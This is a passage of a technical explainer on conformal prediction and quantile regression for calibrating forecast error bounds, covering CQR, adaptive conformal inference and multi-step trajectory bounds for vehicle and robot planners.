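The five forecast errors used earlier, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.9 metres, illustrate this. At τ = 0.7 the best single bound is 0.5 metres. The largest error pulls up with strength 0.7 and the three smallest pull down with a combined strength of 0.9, so the error at 0.5 must pull up with strength 0.2 to balance them. Two of the five examples therefore pull upwards, so the leave-one-out coverage is 60 per cent, although the bound covers 80 per cent of the examples used to fit it. Refitting without the 0.5 error confirms this, because the best bound drops to 0.3 metres and no longer covers that error.

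If an example's pull is exactly zero, the refitted bound may not be unique, which makes the answer ambiguous. Adding a little random noise to the inputs fixes this, but it is rarely necessary on real data.

The same counting informally gives the 86 per cent figure. With 1,000 examples, 100 inputs and τ = 0.9, the bound passes through about 100 examples. When d/n is small, their pulls are spread roughly evenly between −0.1 and 0.9, so they add up to about 40 upwards. For the pulls to balance, about 50 examples must lie above the bound, pulling up by 45 in total, and 850 below it, pulling down by 85. The bound appears to cover 95 per cent of its training data. But about 90 of the 100 examples it passes through pull upwards, and together with the 50 above the bound they make 140 misses, or 14 per cent.

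### Three corrections that use all the data

The simplest correction raises the quantile level until the leave-one-out coverage reaches the target. At high values of d/n a higher level isn't enough, so the full method also adds a penalty on large slopes. If several combinations of level and penalty give the right coverage, the method chooses the one whose misses are least correlated with any single input, so that they don't concentrate in, for example, rainy conditions.

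Another correction sets the intercept to a constant instead of fitting it, fits the slopes around it, and raises the constant until the leave-one-out coverage reaches the target. This method also needs the penalty. In simulations with noise of standard deviation 1 and d/n of at least 0.3, the unpenalized version almost always chose the largest constant available, 10, and still covered too little. Larger constants made no difference, presumably because the slopes changed to offset them.

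The third approach adapts full conformal inference, which adds the new situation to the training data with a guessed outcome and refits the model. The bound is the largest guess that the refitted model covers. If the examples are independent and come from one distribution, coverage is at least τ without further assumptions, but the bound is often much too large when the model has many inputs.

A randomized version gives coverage of exactly τ by comparing the guess's pull with a randomly drawn threshold. This is awkward for a planner because two identical situations can get very different margins. In simulations with 40 inputs and 200 examples, the average bound varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw, and the miss rate ranged from about half to twice the target. The deterministic correction uses the τ-quantile of the pulls in the training data as a fixed threshold. Its coverage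 is not guaranteed to be exactly τ, but approaches τ as the numbers of inputs and examples grow together. The deterministic correction also takes far more computation during operation than the other two corrections, which only need a weighted sum of the inputs for each new situation.

All three corrections kept coverage close to 90 per cent in tests with 400 training examples from the crime data and 200 from data on how often people shared news articles. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which held back a quarter of the data for calibration, also reached the target. Ordinary quantile regression missed more often as the number of inputs grew.

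The adjusted level and the added constant produced the narrowest intervals. With many inputs, the randomized conformal method's intervals were up to twice as wide as the adjusted level's. The fixed threshold gave wider intervals than the adjusted level or the constant, but its misses were less correlated with the inputs. The penalty probably explains the difference, because it shrinks the slopes and so makes the bound respond less to the situation. Even so, the misses of the two penalized methods were much less correlated with the inputs than those of ordinary quantile regression or CQR.

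The theory behind these corrections assumes a linear model with Gaussian inputs and independent examples, although tests on real data suggest that the Gaussian assumption isn't essential. Engineers could apply the corrections to the final layer of a neural network if they trained the other layers on different data. If they trained the whole network on the same examples, the leave-one-out shortcut would fail, because removing an example would also change the earlier layers. They would then have to retrain the network once per example, which is rarely practical for a large forecaster.

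## Correcting the bound with held-out data

For a network trained as a whole, engineers can correct the bounds with a calibration set instead. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, turned this idea into a procedure that works with any quantile model and guarantees average coverage. The procedure, CQR, has five steps:

1. Split the recorded approaches at random into a training set and a calibration set of n approaches.
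2. Fit a lower and an upper quantile on the training set, usually at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2.
3. For each calibration approach with outcome y, compute the score max(lower − y, y − upper).
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. In every new situation, subtract this score from the lower end and add it to the upper end.

The score is positive if the outcome falls outside the interval and negative if it falls inside. For the braking cars, the interval runs from 4 metres short of the forecast point to the point itself. A car that ends up 0.3 metres beyond the point scores 0.3, while a car that stops 1 metre short scores −1 because it is 1 metre inside the nearer end.

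A bound on the size of the error has only one end to correct, so the score is the size of the error minus the bound. Suppose the engineers hold back 99 approaches and allow a miss rate of 10 per cent, so k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.15 metres, they add 0.15 metres to every bound. A bound of 0.4 metres on a straight road becomes 0.55 metres, and one of 1.2 metres at a junction becomes 1.35 metres. The original bounds were too low for at least ten of the 99 approaches.

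### The rank argument

A new approach stays within its corrected bound exactly when its score is at most 0.15 metres, the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If the approaches are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with those 99. It is at most the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

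The same reasoning gives a coverage of k/(n + 1) for any n, as long as no two scores are equal. Because k is rounded up, this coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can push coverage higher. Romano and colleagues saw this on two datasets of Facebook comments, where many scores were equal and the intervals from one of their models had coverage above the target.

The rule uses n + 1 instead of n because the new approach's score is ranked along with the n calibration scores. With ten calibration scores, the ninth smallest would cover only 82 per cent (9/11) of new approaches. The rule uses the tenth, which covers 91 per cent (10/11).

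The proof uses exchangeability only to show that every rank is equally likely. This step requires that the approaches be exchangeable and that all scores be computed with the same fixed formula. Fitting the quantile model on separate data meets the second requirement, whereas scores from the training approaches would tend to rank too low.

Average coverage is correct however bad the quantile model is, because the proof uses only the ranks of the scores. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts an error of zero everywhere. The scores are then the errors themselves, so the correction is a high quantile of the errors, and every situation gets the same bound.

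### Negative corrections

The correction can also shrink the bounds. If the 90th smallest score is −0.1 metres, at least 90 of the 99 errors were at least 0.1 metres below their bounds, so the two example bounds drop to 0.3 and 1.1 metres. This is useful because fitted quantiles are sometimes too wide. In experiments by Romano and colleagues, uncorrected quantile forests, which combine many decision trees, covered 92.6 per cent of outcomes against a target of 90 per cent.

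A negative correction moves both ends of every interval inward by the same amount, so the narrowest intervals can disappear. Suppose the interval on an empty road runs from −0.05 to 0.05 metres and the correction is −0.08. The lower end moves to 0.03 and the upper end to −0.03, so the lower end is now above the upper end. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) treats the result as an empty set. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, counts every empty set as a miss.

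The guarantee already allows for these misses, but the planner still needs a region to avoid. Engineers can ensure there is always a region by setting a minimum size, which cannot reduce coverage. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) similarly keeps a mobile robot's safety margin from dropping below the robot's radius of 0.17 metres.

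### One calibration set can be unlucky

The guaranteed 90 per cent is an average over calibration sets as well as situations, but a vehicle normally drives with bounds from only one calibration set. If the 99 approaches in that set happened to be easy, the correction is too small on every drive until the engineers calibrate again. For this reason, *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the usual guarantee. It also notes that the guarantee is the same however small the calibration set is.

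The spread has an exact formula if the approaches are independent and the scores continuous. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, because only ranks matter, each score can be replaced by the probability that a new score is lower, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Coverage is then the 90th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. When the kth smallest of n scores is used, coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, a result that *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits to Vovk in 2012.

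The mean of Beta(90, 10) is 0.9, and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or about 0.03. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set yields coverage well below the target. The table shows the mean and the lower tail for a target of 90 per cent.

| Calibration approaches | Score used | Standard deviation of coverage | Calibration sets that give less than 85% coverage |
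|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | largest | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.9 points | almost none |

With 99 approaches, about 46 per cent of calibration sets give coverage below 90 per cent, though usually not far below.

Engineers who want more certainty can use a stricter score, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* proposes for small calibration sets. For example, if they use the 95th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th, about 97 per cent of calibration sets give coverage of at least 90 per cent. This makes the bound larger and raises average coverage to 95 per cent. They can also collect more data. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which concerns the set of states that a system can reach, uses the inverse of the Beta distribution to find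 how many calibration examples a chosen confidence requires.

Testing the corrected bound on new approaches adds more noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that measured coverage follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. With 99 calibration approaches and 100 test approaches, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 4.2 percentage points, so a result of 84 per cent is only weak evidence that something is wrong.

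All these figures assume independent approaches, so successive frames from the same drive count for much less.

### Constant, scaled and quantile-based bounds

CQR is one of several ways to build a bound from held-out data. The simplest takes the k-th smallest absolute forecast error and uses it as the margin everywhere. A scaled version divides each error by a predicted spread, finds the k-th smallest ratio, and multiplies it by the predicted spread in each new situation. All these methods have the same coverage guarantee, so they differ mainly in how large their bounds are.

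Romano and colleagues compared them on eleven public datasets, with 20 random splits of each and a target coverage of 90 per cent. They divided the outcomes in each dataset by their average size so that interval lengths were comparable across datasets.

| Method | Length, forest | Coverage, forest (%) | Length, network | Coverage, network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 2.24 | 89.99 | 2.16 | 89.92 |
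| Scaled by predicted spread | 1.82 | 89.95 | 1.81 | 89.95 |
| CQR | 1.41 | 90.33 | 1.40 | 90.05 |
| Quantile regression without correction | 2.23 | 92.62 | 1.49 | 88.51 |

With neural networks, CQR's intervals were 35 per cent shorter than constant-width intervals and 23 per cent shorter than scaled ones. CQR gave the shortest intervals of the conformal methods on ten of the eleven datasets.

Romano and colleagues attribute the weakness of the scaled method to its having to learn the spread from errors on the training set, which tend to be too small. If a network fits its training data almost perfectly, those errors contain little information about where its forecasts are poor. The correction factor then has to be large, and the bounds adapt less to the situation.

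More surprisingly, CQR's intervals were shorter than those of the uncorrected network, even though that network trained on twice as much data and had lower coverage. One likely reason is that Romano and colleagues tuned the quantile levels by cross-validation within the training set, which gave levels less extreme than the nominal ones. The calibration step then restored coverage. This is the opposite of fitting a higher level to offset undercoverage, and it may work because a model can estimate moderate quantiles more precisely than extreme ones.

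Ordinary CQR limits the total number of misses but not how they divide between the two ends of the interval, which matters if misses at only one end are dangerous. Romano and colleagues also give a version that calibrates each end with its own scores and share of α. Its intervals were longer, with a length of 1.58 for the network compared with 1.40 for ordinary CQR.

### Should the correction grow with the bound?

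Adding 0.15 metres enlarges the bound on the straight road by 38 per cent but the bound at the junction by only 13 per cent. An alternative is to enlarge both by the same percentage. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) tests two such variants. One divides the score by the width of the interval, and the other divides it by the distance from the predicted median to the end being corrected. With the first, a correction of 0.1 would extend each end of a 0.8-metre interval by 0.08 metres and each end of a 2.4-metre interval by 0.24 metres.

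CQR, which uses the constant correction, had the shortest average intervals on all twelve real datasets, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between repetitions. On the bike-sharing data, for example, the average widths were 0.503 for CQR and 0.520 and 0.521 for the variants. The largest gap was on data about blog comments, where the width-scaled intervals were 15 per cent longer than CQR's. Each method used its own best model and data split in this comparison.

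The median-based variant sometimes produced extremely wide intervals because its score divides by the distance to the median, which can be close to zero. Dividing by the full width instead makes this less likely.

Another type of score adjusts the quantile level instead of the distance. If the model's 0.95 quantile covers too little, calibration might show that its 0.97 quantile gives the right coverage, and the planner then uses the 0.97 quantile in every situation. How much each bound widens then depends on the model's predictions for that situation, but the model must predict many quantiles instead of two.

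CQR led the 2019 comparisons, but it no longer leads when newer methods are included. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) compared several methods using the same quantile network. Either a histogram-based method or the paper's own interquantile method produced the narrowest intervals, depending on the dataset, and the interquantile method needed much less computation. CQR's intervals were about as wide as those of one older alternative and sometimes narrower than those of another.

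How much a correction helps also depends on the original model. Zhao and colleagues applied constant, scaled, CQR and level-based corrections to seven pretrained models and an older tree-based model on 81 datasets. All four corrections usually brought average coverage closer to the target, but none reliably fixed coverage in the situations where a model's coverage was worst. The pretrained models' coverage was already close to 90 per cent, so CQR changed them only modestly. The tree-based model's intervals covered too many outcomes. CQR narrowed them considerably, but they remained wider than those of all seven pretrained models.

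Kumar and colleagues compared a constant conformal margin for robot planning with a learned margin plus a constant offset. The second method resembles CQR but doesn't use the pinball loss. They ran 1,250 simulated trials per method with faulty sensing, such as laser scanners that miss glass. The robot reached its goal in 91.5 per cent of trials with the learned margin and 87.8 per cent with the constant one. Compared with a planner without conformal margins, paths were 4.5 per cent longer with the learned margin and 12.2 per cent longer with the constant one.

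The learned margin let the robot pass closer to obstacles in wide passages and kept more clearance at doorways and corners. However, the printed formula for the offset subtracts the true distance from the predicted margin, the reverse of the CQR score. The results therefore support varying the margin more strongly than they support a coverage guarantee.

### How much data to hold back

Every example used for calibration is one fewer for training. Romano and colleagues split the data equally between the two. Sesia and Candès tried training shares from 10 to 98 per cent and found that 70 to 90 per cent was a reasonable compromise on all their datasets. Training on less data made the intervals adapt poorly to the situation, while calibrating on less made coverage vary more. On their smallest dataset, with 1,030 examples, CQR's coverage averaged 87.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of about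 6 points between repetitions.

Yao and colleagues derived how the average difference in length between CQR's intervals and the ideal ones depends on the amount of data. For N training examples and n calibration examples, it is at most of the order of

1/√N + 1/(α²N) + 1/√n + exp(−α²n).

The second term grows as 1/α², so reducing the miss rate α from 10 to 1 per cent makes it a hundred times larger. The last term becomes small only when n is well above 1/α², which is 100 for a miss rate of 10 per cent and 10,000 for 1 per cent. The whole expression is an upper limit, so the actual difference may be smaller. The proof also assumes that the true quantiles are linear in the inputs and that no outcome in the range is very rare. The second assumption is unlikely to hold for events such as emergency stops.

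### A collision-warning system and its calibration data

*Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (Hu, Shi et al., 2025) uses CQR in a system that warns drivers of an impending crash. A network takes 0.8 seconds of motion from surrounding vehicles and forecasts their positions over the next 1.2 seconds. A second output branch predicts the quantiles. With a target of 90 per cent, coverage was 87.5 per cent before the correction and 91.3 per cent after. The corrected intervals were 44.4 per cent smaller than fixed ones.

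The system uses prediction uncertainty to issue warnings, not to keep the vehicle out of the predicted intervals. It combines the uncertainty with quantities such as distance, relative speed and road curvature in a risk score, and warns when the score is unusually high compared with its recent values. The 90 per cent therefore applies to the forecasts and not to the warnings. Hu and colleagues removed or replaced several components to measure their effects, but not CQR, so it is unclear whether the intervals improved the warnings.

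Some of the published figures also conflict. The paper gives an average interval width for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds ahead, although the forecasts end at 1.2 seconds. It also reports that the system missed 6.8 per cent of dangerous situations, but a recall of 89.6 per cent would mean that the system missed 10.4 per cent.

Hu and colleagues calibrated the intervals on "the validation set". Developers normally use a validation set to choose between models or decide when to stop training. The paper doesn't state whether Hu and colleagues also used this set for either purpose, and it doesn't give the sizes of the data splits.

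Using the same data for both purposes would undermine the guarantee. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains that choosing a model by its results on the calibration set breaks the symmetry between those examples and the new one. The chosen model may have done well partly because those examples suited it. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues warn in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) that picking the smallest of several valid prediction sets can invalidate coverage in the same way.

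Suppose engineers calibrate 20 equally good models on 99 approaches each and keep the one with the smallest correction. If the models' coverages vary independently, the chosen model's coverage averages about 84 per cent instead of 90. If all 20 use the same 99 approaches, their coverages are correlated and the loss is smaller. Hu and colleagues report coverage slightly above the target at all five levels they tested, which shows no sign of such a loss.

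*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* restores the symmetry by including the new situation, with each possible outcome, in the choice of model. This takes extra computation for every new situation. Using separate data is simpler. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) divided each of 57 datasets into 65 per cent for training, 10 for validation, 15 for calibration and 10 for testing.

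## Correcting the bound while the system runs

CQR fixes its correction before the vehicle sets off, and its guarantee requires exchangeable data. Successive frames of one drive aren't exchangeable, because a large error in one frame usually carries over to the next. If the last five scores were among the highest of the drive, the next one probably will be too, so the rank argument fails.

Slower changes also break exchangeability. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives an example from the 2020 US presidential election, when *The Washington Post* used CQR to predict vote totals in counties that had not yet reported. The counties would have been exchangeable if they had reported in random order, but eastern counties tend to report before western ones. When Gibbs and Candès replayed the count by time zone, the coverage of ordinary CQR dropped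 sharply each time the count reached a new zone.

A vehicle soon observes where the other car went, so it can correct the bound as it drives. It widens the bound whenever the prediction error exceeds it and narrows it slightly otherwise. This keeps the average rate of exceedances near the target without assuming exchangeability.

### Widen after a miss, narrow after a hit

Gibbs and Candès call their version adaptive conformal inference. It still takes the correction from ranked scores, but it varies the miss rate used to choose among them. At step t, the bound uses the score that a share 1 − α(t) of past scores stay below. After the vehicle observes the outcome, the update is

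α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size. A lower α(t) gives a wider bound.

With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0475 and a hit raises it by 0.0025, so 19 hits offset one miss. Starting from α(1) = 0.05, one miss reduces α(t) to 0.0025, and the next bound uses roughly the 99.75th percentile of the scores. A second miss in a row makes α(t) negative. No recorded score is then high enough to serve as the bound, so the bound is infinite for the next 18 steps.

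The proof of the guarantee depends on these infinite bounds. When α(t) is below 0, no outcome can fall outside the bound, so α(t) must rise. When α(t) is above 1, the bound is empty and every outcome is a miss, so α(t) must fall. A single step changes α(t) by less than γ, which keeps it between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps cancels all the intermediate values and leaves

average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

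The average miss rate is therefore within (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT) of the target. In the example this is 20/T. At ten steps per second, it is 0.2 after 10 seconds (100 steps) and 0.01 after a little over three minutes (2,000 steps). The result holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if the other driver tries to defeat the forecaster.

Most of that allowance is for having too few misses. The miss rate exceeds the target only if α(T+1) is below α(1), and α(T+1) cannot fall below −γ. The number of misses can therefore exceed 5 per cent of the steps by at most (α(1) + γ)/γ = 2, which means at most 7 misses in the first 100 steps. However, the method enforces this strict limit with infinite bounds, which leave the planner no path.

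### Adjusting the width directly

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, adjust the width instead of the level. Their method, Rolling Risk Control, is also the one that Muthali and colleagues use in their planner. It starts from a model's lower and upper quantiles, as CQR does, and moves each end outwards by φ(θ), where θ changes at every step:

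θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ × (miss(t) − α).

The simplest choice is φ(θ) = θ. With distances in metres and α = γ = 0.05, a miss moves each end out by 4.75 centimetres, and a hit moves each end back in by 2.5 millimetres.

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that this kind of update is a gradient step on the pinball loss. The derivative of the expected loss is F(q) − τ, with τ = 1 − α. For a single outcome, F(q) is 1 after a hit and 0 after a miss, so the derivative is α or −(1 − α). Subtracting γ times this derivative from q, where γ is the step size, gives the update above.

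Steps of 4.75 centimetres are slow if the bound suddenly has to grow by 4 metres, which takes 85 misses in a row. Feldman and colleagues therefore use a function φ that stretches θ. In their exponential version, φ(θ) is e^θ − 1 for positive θ and 1 − e^(−θ) for negative θ. A miss still adds about 5 centimetres to the bound when θ is near zero, but it adds 36 centimetres when θ is 2. Growing by 4 metres then takes only 34 misses.

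Another version also takes into account how far the last outcome was from the edge of the interval. It produced the narrowest intervals on five datasets of electricity use, prices, traffic and wind power. (The printed formula would narrow the interval after a miss, so one of its signs is presumably a misprint.)

The quantile model can keep learning during operation, whereas CQR requires a new calibration after retraining. The system first checks each outcome against the bound the old model produced, and only then uses it as a training example.

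The formal guarantee requires the interval to become infinite when θ exceeds an upper limit and empty when θ drops below a lower one. Feldman and colleagues set these limits at 9,999 and −9,999. Even with the largest step size they tried, 0.35, the guarantee would not limit the miss rate over the first 57,000 steps. Coverage was still on target over the 12,000 steps they measured. Engineers can calculate a more useful figure after a drive, because the average miss rate minus α is exactly (θ(T+1) − θ(1)) / (γT). If γ = 0.05 and θ ends 3 metres higher after 12,000 steps, the miss rate was half a percentage point above α.

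### Choosing the step size

A large step size makes the bound adapt quickly but fluctuate, while a very small one leaves it almost fixed. Gibbs and Candès use γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 5 per cent, the bound then becomes infinite after 11 misses in a row instead of 2, and the permitted excess rises from 2 misses to 11.

They also analyse a simplified model of drift, in which the best step size γ is the square root of twice the average change per step in the ideal α(t). If the ideal value changes by 0.0002 per step, γ should be about 0.02. Engineers rarely know how fast conditions will drift, so Feldman and colleagues suggest trying several step sizes on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest pinball loss.

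A good quantile model makes the choice less critical. When Gibbs and Candès forecast stock volatility, coverage stayed close to 90 per cent if they divided each error by the predicted volatility, but strayed much further from that level if they used raw errors, whose typical size changed with the market. Similarly, if a bound already widens when brake lights come on, the feedback has less to correct.

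### When feedback arrives late

A forecast of the next three seconds cannot be fully scored until three seconds have passed, or 30 steps at ten steps per second. Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) points out that when outcomes are delayed, the updates rely on outdated information.

*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that the delay can also cause overcorrection, because the system issues several forecasts before the first correction takes effect. Suppose a driver starts to swerve and 30 forecasts miss before any of them can be scored. With α = γ = 0.05, these misses lower α(t) from 0.05 to −1.375. The bound becomes infinite and is finite again only after 550 hits, which take almost a minute.

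*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) handles delayed scores in a planner for robots that walk through crowds. The robot forecasts pedestrians' positions over the next 12 steps and keeps a separate bound for each number of steps ahead. It stores every forecast with the bound used at the time. When the outcome arrives, the robot compares the forecast's error with the stored bound, since the current bound may have changed.

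The update has two parts. The proportional part moves the bound after each hit or miss, as before. The integral part depends on how far the running total of misses is above or below the target, and it makes the bound infinite if the excess grows too large.

Guo and colleagues prove that the average miss rate for forecasts one step ahead exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. This limit shrinks very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/log T, where T is the number of steps. If the scale constant in their formula is 1, the limit is still 21 percentage points after 2,000 steps and 14 after 100,000. The proof does not cover forecasts further ahead.

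CoCoNav first plans a path using the bounds as soft penalties, then checks the whole path against them. If the path fails, the robot checks a set of slowing, turning and stopping manoeuvres, and brakes if none passes. The guarantee on clearance from pedestrians adds two terms to the allowed miss rate: the share of steps in which the robot failed to track a pedestrian, and the share in which no manoeuvre passed the check. An infinite bound therefore weakens the guarantee without violating it.

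In a simulated crowd of eight people walking in different directions, Guo and colleagues compared three ways of updating the bounds.

| Update | Reached the goal | Came too close to someone | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 20% | 10% | 58.6 |
| Proportional part only | 100% | 20% | 29.5 |
| Proportional and integral parts | 100% | 20% | 28.8 |

With plain adaptive conformal prediction, the bounds repeatedly became infinite and the planner often found no feasible path. The integral part made little difference here, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping the bounds finite. The robot came too close to people more often with the two methods that kept the bounds finite, although the samples may be small. The paper's main comparison used ten trials per setting, so a single trial changes a rate by ten percentage points.

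### Adapting quantiles to a new user

*Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) combines quantile regression with adaptive conformal inference for an assistive robot arm. The user's joystick has two axes but the arm has seven joints, so a neural network predicts the joint movements the user intends. The network also predicts a lower and an upper quantile for each joint. Its training loss is the squared error of the prediction plus a pinball loss for each quantile.

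Because the joints can move on different scales, Zhao and colleagues multiply the intervals by a common factor instead of adding a constant. The score is the smallest factor that stretches the intervals around the prediction enough to contain every joint's true movement. They use adaptive conformal inference to choose a factor from past scores, with γ = 0.005 and a target coverage of 90 per cent. The table gives coverage on new demonstrations, in per cent.

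| Task | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cup, after training on two different grips | 52.7 | 92.6 |
| Reaching a goal by a direct path | 82.1 | 91.9 |
| Reaching a goal by a very indirect path | 68.8 | 90.2 |
| Grasping a cup, after training on imprecise movements | 40.2 | 93.8 |
| Reaching a goal, after training on imprecise movements | 99.4 | 89.0 |

The correction widened the average interval from 0.035 to 0.044 in the fourth test and narrowed it from 0.012 to 0.009 in the last.

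The correction worked less well when people used the joystick differently from the people in the training data. It raised coverage for these users from below 10 per cent, but not to 90 per cent. One of the two recordings had only 35 steps. With these settings, the guarantee allows up to 21 misses beyond the expected 10 per cent, so up to 70 per cent of the 35 outcomes could fall outside the bound without violating the guarantee.

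The results also depend on knowing the right answer after each step, which Zhao and colleagues did because they replayed recorded movements. In live use, the system could measure what the arm did but not what the user had wanted. Forecasting other cars doesn't have this problem, because a vehicle's sensors can record where the cars went.

### The long-run average and the present moment

A method can have perfect average coverage and still be useless. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a method as a baseline. For a target of 95 per cent, it would ignore the data and give 19 infinite intervals, then an empty one. The average miss rate is exactly 5 per cent, but each interval's chance of missing is either zero or one.

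The problem shows up in the pinball loss, which is large when bounds are very wide. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore also limit the *regret*, which is the total pinball loss minus that of the best fixed bound chosen in hindsight. Regret can be low on average but high over some period, so they run several copies of the update that start at different times and give more weight to those that have performed well. This limits the regret over every period, but low regret does not by itself guarantee coverage.

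Adaptive conformal inference is much better than the useless baseline, but its coverage at a given moment can also be far from the target. Suppose a vehicle drives along an empty road for 100 steps without a miss. With α = γ = 0.05, α(t) rises from 0.05 to 0.30. If the vehicle then reaches a busy junction, its bound uses only the 70th percentile of past scores, and it takes six misses in a row to bring α(t) back below 0.05. The average miss rate stays within its limits because it combines the misses at the junction with the hits on the empty road.

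Some fluctuation is unavoidable even when conditions never change. A bound with exactly a 5 per cent chance of missing at each of 10,000 independent steps would miss 500 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05 allows at most 502 misses, so it must override a correct bound whenever chance produces too many.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this conflict can be avoided if the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows at least as fast as √T. Enforcing any tighter limit makes coverage at each moment converge more slowly. Shrinking the step size over time reduces the fluctuations, but Gui and colleagues do better by calibrating on all past scores and intervening only when the next outcome could break the limit. Their intervention is again an infinite or empty bound, and they leave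 open how to keep bounds informative when conditions drift.

Misses can also come in runs, which is dangerous for a planner that relies on the next update to correct the last mistake. Feldman and colleagues measured this with a counter of the most recent consecutive misses. If misses were independent with probability α, the counter would average α/(1 − α), or 1/9 for a target coverage of 90 per cent. On their datasets the average was higher, even though coverage was on target. They used the counter in place of miss(t), with 1/9 as its target, so that a third miss in a row widens the interval more than three times as much as the first. This brought the counter's average down to 1/9 and kept coverage valid.

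Misses can also cluster within an image. In another experiment, Feldman and colleagues estimated the distance to every pixel in video from a moving car, with a target coverage of 80 per cent. Average coverage was on target, but in 17 per cent of frames the intervals covered less than 60 per cent of the pixels at the centre of the image, which usually shows the road ahead. Adding a second feedback rule for the centre reduced such frames to 9.9 per cent, against a target of 10, and raised overall coverage to 85.6 per cent. Engineers must decide in advance which part of the image needs its own rule.

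## Bounds for whole trajectories and several agents

A plan is safe only if the other car stays inside its region at every step, so the planner relies on several bounds at once. Suppose a plan covers three seconds in six steps, and each region holds with probability 95 per cent. By the union bound, the chance that at least one region fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. Six miss rates of 5 per cent add up to 30 per cent, so the guarantee for the whole plan is only 70 per cent.

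If each of six steps has 95 per cent coverage and misses at different steps are independent, joint coverage is 0.95⁶, or 73.5 per cent. It reaches 95 per cent only if all the misses fall in the same 5 per cent of plans. Forecast errors tend to persist from one step to the next, so the true figure is often in between, but it can't be worked out from the coverage at each step alone. Muthali and colleagues report coverage separately for six steps on recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset, and it ranged from 96.2 to 98.5 per cent, above their 95 per cent target. The six miss rates add up to 16.5 per cent, so all six regions may have held at once in as few as 83.5 per cent of cases.

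The same loss affects a model that forecasts the machine's own motion by feeding each one-step prediction back in as the next input. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) bounds the error after j steps by q × (1 + L + … + L^(j−1)), where q bounds each one-step error and L is the largest factor by which one step can magnify an existing error. With q = 0.1 metres and L = 1.2, the bound grows to almost 1 metre after six steps, and the guaranteed probability falls to 1 − 6α.

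### A stricter level at each step

The simplest remedy is to limit the miss rate at each of the T steps to α/T. For six steps and a joint target of 95 per cent, each region must contain the true value with probability 99.17 per cent. If the errors are Gaussian, this widens each bound from 1.96 to 2.64 standard deviations, or by 35 per cent. Errors with heavier tails require a larger increase.

A stricter level also requires more data. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* points out that a finite bound at level α/T requires at least T/α − 1 calibration trajectories, which is 119 for six steps and 499 for 25. With only the minimum, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so a single unusual trajectory can determine it.

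*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measures how cautious this correction is for forecasts of simulated pedestrians' positions at 20 steps over 2.5 seconds and of a simulated F-16 fighter jet's altitude at 25 steps. With a joint target of 95 per cent, the stricter levels gave joint coverage of 99.45 per cent for the pedestrians and 99.3 per cent for the jet. The regions failed about a ninth as often as the target allowed for the pedestrians and about a seventh as often for the jet. They were therefore larger than necessary, and a planner would have had to avoid the extra space.

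### One score per trajectory

Engineers can avoid dividing α by giving each calibration trajectory a single score, its largest scaled error:

score = max(a₁ × error₁, …, a_T × error_T).

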